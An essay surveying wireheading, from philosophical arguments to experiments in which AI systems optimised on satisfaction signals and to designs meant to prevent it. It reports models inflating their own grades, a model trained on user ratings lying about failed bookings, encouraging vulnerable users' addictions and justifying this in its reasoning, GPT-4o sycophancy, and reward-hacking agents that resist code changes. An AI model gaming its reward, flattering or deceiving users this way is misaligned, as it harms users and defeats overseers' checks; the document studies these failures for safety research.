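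In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) thinks that people dismiss wireheading too quickly, partly because attacking hedonism makes them look sophisticated. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or anticipation, and slow euphoria comes from opioids, massage or a hug. What he calls spiritual euphoria comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs and changes how a person sees life as a whole.

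Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that wireheading can go wrong. Drugs cause tolerance, and the body also counteracts their effects. Too much of a calming drug leads to a long period of mild anxiety, and too much of a stimulant to one of mild depression. Fast euphoria also reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one activity for tens of hours. It can even change whom they identify with, so that someone who normally saves for her retirement in 2059 may, on the drug, care only about herself during the next few hours. He wants to combine psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods so that people can stay happy without losing their other interests.

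He goes beyond the evidence when he writes that electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens avoids tolerance and that the bliss does not seem to diminish. The studies of rats and patients leave both questions open. But his main concern is whether people could wirehead themselves without regretting it. If he succeeded, his wireheads would still plan, explore and look after one another, and many of the usual objections would not apply to them. They would be very unlike the motionless minds that use the fewest resources.

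### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology has removed every practical need for human effort. Machines work better than people, and may even be better at choosing presents or bringing up children. People can also alter their own minds, so they need not be bored. Bostrom takes pleasure seriously as part of a good life in such a world, and considers four things that could accompany it.

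He calls one of them the texture of experience. People could take pleasure in beauty, understanding or love, instead of having only a bare good feeling. They could also be active for the sake of the activity, such as by walking in the hills with no need to get anywhere. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they follow the rules even though carrying the ball to the hole would be easier. Some purposes would not have to be invented, because people have ties to one another and to their traditions. For example, if a grandmother wanted her grandson to sing at her birthday party, a machine with a better voice could not do it for him.

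A hedonist need not object to any of this if pleasure stays as high as before. With a fixed population and plenty of resources, an active life with stimulation can contain as much pleasure as lying still with a wire, as in the earlier worked example. A machine that gave some probability to each theory could then provide the fuller life with almost no loss of pleasure. The theories conflict when the resources for that life could instead support more minds, or when the most intense pleasure excludes everything else from a life.

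Part of Nozick's objection still applies even in Bostrom's utopia. Nozick wanted people to make a difference to the world, but in a solved world a machine could always have produced the same result. Pleasure can make this easier to bear, though people's efforts would still be unnecessary.

### Deciding without knowing which theory is true

Someone who can't decide whether hedonism is true may still have to choose whether to wirehead. Suppose a woman has 50 years to live and wireheading is irreversible. An ordinary year is worth 60 to her whether or not hedonism is true. A year of wireheading is worth 100 if hedonism is true and 20 if it is false, because she would then have lost most of what matters. She thinks hedonism has a 60 per cent chance of being true.

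| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Ordinary life throughout | 50 × 60 = 3,000 |
| Wire now | 50 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) = 3,400 |
| Wait ten years, learn the truth, then choose | 10 × 60 + 40 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60) = 3,960 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then wire | 10 × 60 + 40 × 68 = 3,320 |

Wiring herself now is better than never doing it, but she should probably wait. Waiting gains 560 if she learns whether hedonism is true and loses 80 if she learns nothing, so it is worthwhile if her chance of learning the truth is more than one in eight. Even that chance may seem optimistic, since philosophers have argued about hedonism for over two thousand years. But she might also learn other useful things, such as whether the bliss fades.

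The calculation assumes that the two theories measure value in the same units, and there is no agreed way to check this. It is also very sensitive to extreme values under either theory. If a year of wireheading were worth 10,000 under hedonism, wiring herself now would have a higher expected value than an ordinary life even if she gave hedonism only a 1 per cent chance of being true. A machine that reasoned this way could wirehead everyone because of a theory it rated as almost certainly false. This is a reason to distrust simple averaging across moral theories when one of them assigns enormous value to one outcome.

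Waiting also harms some people. Pearce points out that for hundreds of millions of people time "hangs heavy", and Nozick explicitly excluded lives of torture from his question. Relieving severe pain or depression is good on almost any view, and a person in agony has less to lose. A cautious policy could begin with these patients and offer treatments they can stop.

To be able to stop the treatment in practice, and not only in theory, a wirehead would need a break long enough for any craving to fade, and her relationships and skills would have to survive her absence. Nozick's machine lets its users out every two years, but she would learn little from ten minutes outside if she spent them longing to go back. Nozick did not object to limited doses of pleasure from the machine. Short trials would also give people some of the knowledge they now lack, if the trials did not change what they wanted.

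Consent matters even if hedonism is true. Hedonism is a theory of what makes a life good for the person living it, and it doesn't imply that others may force a good life on her. Someone who believes in a right to refuse medical treatment can agree that an electrode would benefit her and still think it wrong to insert one against her will. If a well-informed adult asks for wireheading, that right gives nobody grounds to stop her, although a critic may still think she is making a terrible mistake. Her state of mind when she asks also matters. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed more often during the past week were more likely to choose the machine. He tested many possible influences at once, so this may be chance, but it suggests that some people who need treatment would consent to wireheading instead.

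A rule of consent protects people who already exist, but it doesn't rule out creating new minds that feel only pleasure, because such minds cannot refuse beforehand and would not complain afterwards. Pearce has suggested a compromise in which existing people keep the lives they prefer and the space beyond them is filled with "hedonium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. He thinks classical utilitarianism may require this, while most people who care about preferences or about ending suffering would be indifferent to it. The compromise would not satisfy those who think the same resources should go to people who could write novels and make friends.

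## What happened when AI systems were optimised on satisfaction signals

Whether a machine would choose wireheading is partly an empirical question. Nobody has built a system that wireheads people, so the nearest evidence comes from AI systems that researchers or companies optimised on signals of satisfaction. Each case tests part of the argument that a machine maximising measured welfare would wirehead people. The argument's four premises are that the machine's objective counts only a state of people or a measurement of that state, that the machine can produce either one directly, that doing so scores higher than good lives do, and that the machine can find this option and has no reason in its objective to avoid it.

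### Models that grade their own work

The simplest experiment had no users. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version, the model graded each answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but its reward was the true quality of the answer. In a control version, it gave no grades. Since the first two versions differ only in whether the grade sets the reward, any extra grade inflation in the first must come from using the grade as the reward.

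Here the AI wireheads itself and not a person, but the set-up is simple enough for a proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1, and the model can always set the reading to 1. If it does so at every step, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, it collects

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 / (1 − γ)

If the model works honestly for one step and then does the best it can, it collects at most r + γ / (1 − γ), which is 1 − r less than the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ). A model whose honest work earns 0.8 therefore loses 0.2 each time it works honestly, whatever the value of γ. More skill shrinks this loss, but only perfect work (r = 1) removes it.

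After 500 rounds of training, the results matched the proof most closely on the summaries. When the Llama model's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the quality of its summaries, measured by their overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. In the control version, reward and quality both reached about 0.20. The gap between grade and quality was about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where right answers are clearer. Some of the gap on summaries was ordinary overconfidence, since models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grades had no effect on reward. The Mistral model inflated its grades even though it learned to get 75 per cent of its sums right, which shows that a system can wirehead itself while still doing its job.

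Africa and Ting gave the models a way to influence their own reward, so the experiment assumed the first three premises and tested only the fourth. The models, which were far smaller than today's best, learned to exploit it through ordinary training. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might not exploit it, or might do so more subtly.

### Simulated users

A thumbs-up from a user is harder for a model to get than a grade it gives itself, because a person has to give it. Williams, Carroll (who had also led the work on Bob and the conspiracy theories) and colleagues studied what a model learns when it is trained to get thumbs-up, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch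 of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then held the next batch.

There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users described a harmful desire, such as a wish to take drugs again, and liked replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to act on the desire. In the second, users asked the model to book a trip but could not see that the booking tool had failed. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky that would improve their mood for a while, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users expressed political opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were. These behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training.

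Few real people who talk to a chatbot about their addiction would reward it for encouraging the addiction. The researchers therefore made most users in these conversations independent-minded, with ratings that favoured good advice, and a minority gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the minority, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only their addictions, while giving everyone else proper advice.

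Suppose 980 of 1,000 users reward good advice and 20 reward encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 980 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement earns 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns all 1,000 by giving each group what it rewards. The model therefore has to harm the 20 to get the maximum, however small their share of users.

The harm was also hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and with 2 per cent of users vulnerable they showed none. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to stop the harmful replies. Removing conversations that another AI judged harmful worked better, but in the booking task the model went from lying about bookings to talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This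 is a small real case of the difficulty faced by Bostrom's imagined programmer, who forbids one way of producing smiles and gets the next-best way.

Williams and colleagues also had one of the models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the replies, but it would mislead a supervisor who relied on it.

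The experiment gives fairly strong support to the fourth premise, at least for ratings. It also shows a system raising its ratings by exploiting users' weaknesses instead of meeting their needs. But the researchers wrote those weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment cannot show how many real people have them. They reply that a very small number would be enough to produce this behaviour, and they cite a separate study in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead the raters. The model also planned only one or two exchanges ahead, and attempts to train it over ten were too unstable to make it noticeably more harmful. The experiment therefore did not produce the slow reshaping of a person's preferences that the formal models of influence describe.

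### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with real users six months after that paper. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

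User ratings helped cause GPT‑4o's sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong, but the changes weakened the primary reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

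Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that the company had asked its testers to look at tone and style but had not told them to watch for flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but a sample of users responded favourably to the new version, which persuaded the company to release it. The company had also used the same kind of signal to help train the model, so this check was likely to miss whatever the training had got wrong.

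This case involved real users, unlike the simulation, but lacked the simulation's controls. OpenAI changed several things at once and is the only source for what caused the flattery, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from the ratings. The first premise held only in part, because ratings were one of several signals. The flattery appeared when the ratings gained influence relative to the other signals, as the argument predicts.

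The company could correct its mistake within days because users complained, which gave it information that the ratings had not captured. Wireheading would remove this means of correction, because people in permanent bliss would not complain.

### Flattery and people's judgement

OpenAI's account does not show how flattery affects the people who receive it. The best evidence on this is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent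 of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows the average effect of flattery compared with criticism.

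| Experiment | Participants | Belief of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when the quarrel was the participant's own. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 50 per cent of participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

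Participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, and in the two experiments that compared the models most directly, they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "honest". A system that measured welfare by ratings or return visits would therefore count the flattery as a benefit. This supports a weak form of the third premise, because approval, which takes no effort for a model to give, scored higher than advice that might have helped.

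It is less certain whether the flattery made anyone's life worse. The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation, and nobody could check who had been right in the real quarrels. Participants received either approval or criticism, with no neutral replies, because people tended to read those as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The experiments also did not track people's felt utility, so a hedonist could reply that the flattered participants may have been happier.

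*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers longer use, drawing on 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and some 140,000 comments on them. About 1.4 per cent of the discussion raised worries about addiction, and some users compared their need for the chatbot's approval to an addiction. But people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought that approval deliberately and found that it helped, so developers cannot treat every pleasing reply as manipulation. Keyword counts from one forum cannot show how common dependence is or whether the chatbot caused it.

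Newer models also differ widely in how they respond to someone who shows signs of delusion. 404 Media reports an April 2026 comparison of five models, in which the newest GPT and Claude models tested were the safest, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. The safer models became more careful as the conversation went on. Training a chatbot that people like therefore doesn't inevitably make it flatter them.

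### Inputs that maximise a model's own preferences

In the cases that involved real or simulated users, a model could influence them only through conversation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) comes closer to direct maximisation, with a language model in place of the person. The researchers took the model's stated preferences as the target and searched for the input that would satisfy them most.

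The study examined what the researchers call functional wellbeing, which the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* defines as behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. The study covered 56 models and took no position on whether any of them is conscious, according to the Center's *AISN #72*.

The researchers mainly measured preferences by describing two experiences to a model, such as helping someone write good news and helping someone fake an insurance claim, and asking which it preferred. From many such answers they calculated a score for each experience, which was high if the model nearly always chose it. They also asked models to rate their own mood, and gave them a way to end conversations. In larger models these measures agreed more closely, and models ended the low-scoring conversations more often.

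The researchers then optimised the inputs. In Gioino (2026), *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, Ren says the only question guiding the search was "what do you prefer, A or B". The researchers call the results "euphorics".

Researchers used reinforcement learning to write passages that a model would prefer to anything else on offer. The winning passage for Qwen 2.5 72B describes an ordinary contented day, with sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, a cup of tea and a loved one's hand. It ends "now, in this moment, enough". Models preferred a cosy afternoon of this kind to a cure for cancer, and in some contrived comparisons they chose the optimised text over saving a human life. These results show that optimising against a preference score can produce a pleasant description that models rank above things nearly everyone considers more important. They don't show that a model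 would let someone die, because no life depended on the answer.

The images came out very differently. The search for each image began with random coloured dots, worked out how a slight change to each dot would affect the score, adjusted them all, and repeated this 500 times. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, reports that the score for one model started at about −2, passed the best natural picture's score after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. The finished images look like television static to people, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden. When the researchers mixed images with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including a description of the end of world hunger.

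### Why the best text is pleasant and the best image is noise

Both searches had the same goal, but their results differ because they searched different spaces. Readable prose resembles what people already write, and people write warmly about afternoons with friends. Very few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like anything, so a search that can move freely among them will probably end on an image unlike any photograph.

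Reward models predict how much people will like an answer, and developers use these predictions as targets in training. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained another language model to search for text that reward models score highly. They scrambled the link between the words it wrote and the text the reward model received, so its fluent sentences arrived as nonsense. This let the search go beyond ordinary language, and leading reward models scored some of the nonsense higher than sensible answers.

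This matters for the second and fourth premises. A machine that can affect people only by arranging their surroundings might maximise their happiness by giving them something like the contented afternoon. If it could act on their neurons, the same objective might lead it to produce something as different from that afternoon as the static is from a kitten.

### Whether the images please the models or fool them

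After seeing the images, models rated their own mood at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3. They also wrote more cheerfully about unrelated subjects and were less likely to end a conversation. The researchers had optimised none of these measures, so the changes suggest that the measures and the preference score depend on something in common within the models. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

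The repeated-choice experiment is the closest parallel to the rats at the lever. A model was given four options that looked the same. One led to euphoric images, one to attractive ordinary pictures and two to less pleasant ones. After trying each option once, the model could choose freely for the rest of the 100 rounds. Three models chose the euphoric images 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Models were also more willing to carry out unsafe requests when the reward was a euphoric image, though the effect was mostly under 5 percentage points.

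An animal's pressing a lever is evidence that it wants the reward, but doesn't establish that it likes the reward. The same caution applies to an AI system's choices. The system's self-ratings don't reliably show liking either, because they come from the same network that makes the choices, and its training taught it how to talk about feelings.

A simpler explanation is that the models misidentify the images. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake it for something else. The euphorics were made with the same technique. A model that mistakes static for kittens and laughing babies may only be responding as it would to a charming picture. That would account for both its cheerful mood ratings and its cheerful prose, and so for why several measures moved together. It also fits the finding that an image optimised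 for one model has little or no effect on another, which suggests that each image depends on the quirks of a single network. This explanation accounts less well for why the static scored higher than every natural picture, including the charming ones. Perhaps the search found an exaggerated version of whatever the model responds to in such pictures.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that even if AI systems can have welfare, their apparent feelings may belong to the helpful assistant character that the system is playing, not to the system itself. He would take functional wellbeing seriously "without taking it literally yet". Otherwise, people might see consciousness where there is none, or focus on what the character wants and miss what is good or bad for the system behind it.

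*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for deciding when researchers may attribute a welfare state to a model. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* considers a model whose replies become positive while its written reasoning stays negative. If all the other signs also stay negative, the model has probably just stopped expressing a low state. If some signs improve and others don't, it may be wrong to speak of a welfare state at all. Ren's euphorics do fairly well by this standard because the signs mostly moved together, but that does not show that the model feels anything.

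Which explanation is correct may not matter for the argument about maximisers. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined a machine that fills the world with high reward signals without ever determining whether they come with any pleasure. Ren's search did this on a small scale. It needed no information about whether anything felt better to raise the preference score, and it would have worked the same way if nothing did. The Center for AI Safety similarly warns in its newsletter that blindly maximising what AIs prefer is unlikely to give people outcomes they want.

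### How far each case is from wireheading a person

In every case, optimising a signal of satisfaction raised the signal in a way that did not produce the result it was supposed to indicate. This required neither great intelligence nor ill will. Small models learned to do it within a few hundred rounds of training, and the image search had no model of the world. But the cases fall short of wireheading in different ways.

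| Case | What rose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models that grade themselves | A number the model wrote | Any person |
| Simulated users | Ratings from other AI models | Real users, and any means of influence except words |
| GPT-4o update | Real users' ratings, one signal among several | Direct action on the brain, and a way to stop people complaining |
| Flattery experiments | Trust, ratings and belief in being right | A system trained to maximise these, and a measure of lasting pleasure |
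| Euphoric inputs | A model's stated preferences | A human subject, and evidence that anything feels better |

The self-grading models and the euphoric images are the most direct cases of wireheading, since the process acted on the measurement or on what produced it, but they involve no people. Flattery influenced human users through conversation, and they kept their other interests and could leave. A flattered person's pleasure also depends on a belief about themselves, which makes flattery closer to delusion than to stimulating the brain with an electrode.

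The third premise has the least support. Flattery gets higher ratings than honest advice, and static gets a higher preference score than pictures of kittens, but none of these experiments compared the felt utility of a good human life with that of a directly stimulated one. The fourth premise has much better support for readings such as grades and thumbs-up, which even weak optimisers managed to raise without improving what they were meant to measure. Whether a far stronger optimiser would go on to alter people's brains depends on what it could do and what else its designers had required of it.

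## Designs meant to prevent wireheading

The argument that a welfare maximiser would wirehead people needs all four of its premises, so a designer has to make only one of them false. The designer could base the machine's objective on more than people's feelings or measurements of them, score a good life above stimulation, restrict how the machine may change people, or limit how hard it searches for the best option. Few proposals try to make stimulation impossible, because a machine that can cure brain diseases can probably also stimulate brains.

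### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Much of the early work was about machines that deceive themselves. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent change its own observations before they reach it. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an act in the outside world and a program for the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would reprogram it.

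| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations | Produces the observations that would show success |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
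| Knowledge seeker | What it learns about its environment | Mostly leaves it alone, because its own inventions teach it nothing |

The reinforcement learner's choice depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let p be that probability and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box earns at least p. Not using it earns at most p × r + (1 − p), so the agent uses the box once

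p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent whose honest work earns 0.5 needs to be 67 per cent sure before it switches, and one whose work earns 0.8 needs to be 83 per cent sure, so a more competent agent switches later.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated wireheading with an agent that searched a grid for a square that dispensed reward. Another square let the agent modify its own observations. The agent could plan six steps ahead, and as soon as that square was within reach, it stopped searching and went straight there. From then on, every observation gave it maximum reward, and it no longer had any incentive to do anything useful.

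A wireheaded machine might not stay harmless. Ring and Orseau considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it keeps its perfect reward only as long as nothing alters its code.

One remedy is to have the system score the state of the world instead of its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016) illustrate this with chess in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A machine that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss might alter its sensors so that they always read 1. If its utility function refers to the board itself, altering the sensors gains it nothing, because doing so does not put the opponent's king in checkmate.

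Hibbard proposed utility functions of this kind in 2012. These functions need an accurate model of the world, but in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* he points out that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Writing the utility function is a harder problem. It is easy for chess, but Everitt and Hutter give "make humans happy" as an example of a goal that may be very difficult to specify.

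### Machines that learn what to value

Daniel Dewey suggested that the machine should learn its utility function. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), he argued that a machine built to maximise reward has a goal that does not match human goals. *value learning*, an entry on LessWrong, describes his alternative, an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. The value of an action a is

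V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

where h is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function given that history.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone assigns equal probability to its customer being at home or at work, and it can find out which for a small penalty. Finding out has no benefit under its present, undecided utility function. Dewey's agent judges a plan by the utility function it will have afterwards, so it finds out and takes the sandwich to the right place.

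But an agent that judges plans by what it will later believe about its goal may try to influence those beliefs. The post suggests testing for this by asking whether the machine would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains. Even a machine that only picks out handwritten 9s might fail this test, because people correct its mistakes and it could gain by changing what they count as a mistake. The post proposes making the machine predict corrections with a model in which its actions cannot influence them. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some agents of this kind have a motive to influence their later beliefs, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

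Everitt and Hutter's solution does not require anyone to list the forbidden actions. For each state s that its actions might bring about, the agent makes two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r there. C(r | s) is the probability that the state deserves r, given what the agent believes about the right utility function. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

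for every reward and every state that might result. An agent that fixed its sensor at 1 would be certain to observe a reward of 1 without being certain that the state deserved it, so the rule forbids this. The agent can still learn from honest signals. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside should not tell you that there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

In their example, a chess machine is unsure whether it ought to win or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. Without the rule, the machine does best by losing on purpose and fixing its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss "proves" that losing was the goal, so the plan scores 1. With the rule, losing scores

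2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

and the machine prefers the neutral position. The unconstrained machine does to its evidence what another machine did to the pianist's wish, replacing a demanding goal with an easy one.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. A reinforcement learner always chose a state with a faked maximum reward, while under most settings the rule limited the constrained agent to states with an honest signal. They call their results a tentative starting point. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree wherever the signal is honest, and how to ensure this in a complex agent is an open question. Some utility functions assign value to the faked signal itself, and an agent that gave these functions much weight could still deceive itself.

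### Tomasik on whether capable agents would game their reward

Tomasik (2014) suspects that many agents would not wirehead themselves even without a special rule against it. Simple agents do not know how to and would do it only by accident, like a light-seeking robot that stays pressed against a bulb forever. More sophisticated agents understand how but judge the change by their current values. An agent that wants to improve the world can predict that a faked reward would make it stop trying, so it counts the change as a loss. In Tomasik's view, whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it evaluates an action with the utility function it has before the action or the one it has afterwards.

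Tomasik calls the argument speculative and mentions that he has heard of AI systems that did wirehead themselves. The language models that learned to inflate their own grades are another example. They did not need to consider whether to change themselves, since training could strengthen whatever produced higher grades. Tomasik's argument therefore gives little reassurance about systems trained on a signal they can influence. For these systems, Africa and Ting recommend designs in which the agent neither controls nor can gain control of its reward signal.

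### When the valued fact is a feeling

All these designs keep the machine in contact with reality, but that does not protect people from being wireheaded if the machine values how they feel. Suppose a machine has concluded that the right utility function is total felt utility, and it plans to put electrodes in 100 people's brains to raise each of them from 60 to 100. It predicts that its sensors will report 100 for each person and that the true figure will also be 100. Because the two predictions agree, Everitt and Hutter's rule permits the operation, and the machine can wirehead everyone without deceiving itself. Tomasik's argument does not help either, because the operation is an improvement by the machine's present values.

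The rule protects people only when their brains are part of the measuring instrument. If the machine drugged a chess judge so that he awarded it every game, the reward would no longer reflect the true result, and the rule would forbid this as it forbids altering a sensor. The rule would not protect him if his happiness were the goal, because his brain would then be part of the world that the machine is supposed to improve.

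In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard concedes that his 2001 plan to reward machines for human happiness might have led them to alter people so that they expressed more of it. His new design, meant to prevent this, has two stages. First, one system watches people and models them and their surroundings, without choosing actions of its own. Then another system uses the model to plan. For each possible future, it uses a model of each person to score that person's life in that future between 0 and 1, and it averages the scores.

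In Hibbard's design, a model of each person as they are now explores a simulation of the future and scores it. If each person's future version gave the score instead, the system could raise the average score by operating on people's brains.

Like the machine that counted only the pianist's present preferences, Hibbard's system gains nothing by changing people's opinions, because it counts only their past opinions. It also counts only people who exist when it makes its plan, so it has no reason to create new people who are easy to please.

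The design makes the first premise false, because a future's score depends both on the state people are in when it arrives and on what they thought of that state beforehand. The design blocks wireheading only if they disliked the idea, and Wei Dai's question about whether people can judge a pleasure they have never felt applies to them too. A simulation that shows a woman lying still with a smile will probably get a lower score than one that somehow conveys how she feels, so whoever designs the simulation influences the result.

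The other drawback is that the system's record of human values stays fixed while people's values change. Hibbard thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve people's old values, just as people today would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He would therefore have the system relearn everyone's values periodically, perhaps at every step. The design requires this relearning whether or not the system's current goal favours it.

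Relearning brings back some of the danger. At each step the system has no motive to make people easier to please later, but it may change them as a side effect, and the next step starts from the changed people. Everitt and Hutter also point out that an agent whose goals change at every step would try to avoid learning, so that its future selves kept similar goals. In the extreme case it would remove its own ability to learn. A system serving today's values could have the same motive to stop the next update. Hibbard can write the update into the system's definition, but he also has to prevent a capable system from interfering with the update.

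### Counting other goods as well as pleasure

Designers could instead add friendship, knowledge, achievement and other goods to the objective. Suppose an ordinary life scores 60 for feeling and 40 for the other goods together, while stimulation scores 100 and 0. If the other goods have weight w, the totals are

ordinary life = 60 + 40w

stimulation = 100

The two lives tie at w = 1, and any higher weight favours the ordinary life. But if better technology raises the feeling from stimulation to 1,000, the tie moves to w = 23.5. A designer who chose a weight of 2, believing that left a generous margin, would have protected people only until the feeling from stimulation passed 140.

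The weight must also be 23.5 if stimulation still scores 100 but the population can grow. In the earlier example, an ordinary life used ten times the resources of a stimulated mind, so it must score ten times as much, or 1,000.

The weakness comes from adding the goods together, which lets enough of one make up for the complete loss of the rest. The table compares five other formulas that limit this substitution, with w = 2 in those that use a weight. The last column adds a small amount of the other goods, such as one phone call a week from a friend.

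| Rule | Ordinary life (60, 40) | Stimulation (100, 0) | Stronger stimulation (1,000, 0) | Stronger stimulation with a trace of other goods (1,000, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 140 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,006 |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 20.4 | 10 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| Weighted sum, feeling capped at 100 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| Product | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Lower of the two scores | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

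Taking the square root of feeling makes each extra unit count for less, which delays wireheading but doesn't prevent it. A cap works better because stimulation can contribute no more than 100, however strong it is, so any weight above 1 protects a fixed population. However, the machine then assigns no value to raising anyone's happiness beyond the cap, even when they would lose nothing else. The cap also does little if the population can grow, since 1,000 stimulated minds at 100 each still outscore 100 ordinary lives at 140 each.

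If a life's score is the product of its goods, a life containing only pleasure scores zero, and so does any number of such lives. But this gives the machine a reason to add a trace of the other goods. In the last column, a life with almost nothing except pleasure scores higher than an ordinary one. If the population can grow, even ordinary stimulation with the same trace scores higher per unit of resource. It scores 100 × 3 = 300 for one unit, while an ordinary life scores 2,400 for ten units, or 240 per unit.

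Taking the lower score resists both tricks in this example, but it ignores real improvements. If a woman scores 60 for feeling and 40 for everything else, curing her headaches doesn't raise the result until the rest of her life improves. Hibbard found a similar fault in combining different people's scores by taking the lowest. A machine that maximised that score would act only to help the least contented people, and he saw technical problems with people whom nothing could satisfy. He chose a curve that rises more and more slowly, like the square root, and kept every person's score between 0 and 1. This combines a gradual slope with a cap, but he intended it to share benefits fairly among people, not to balance the goods within one life.

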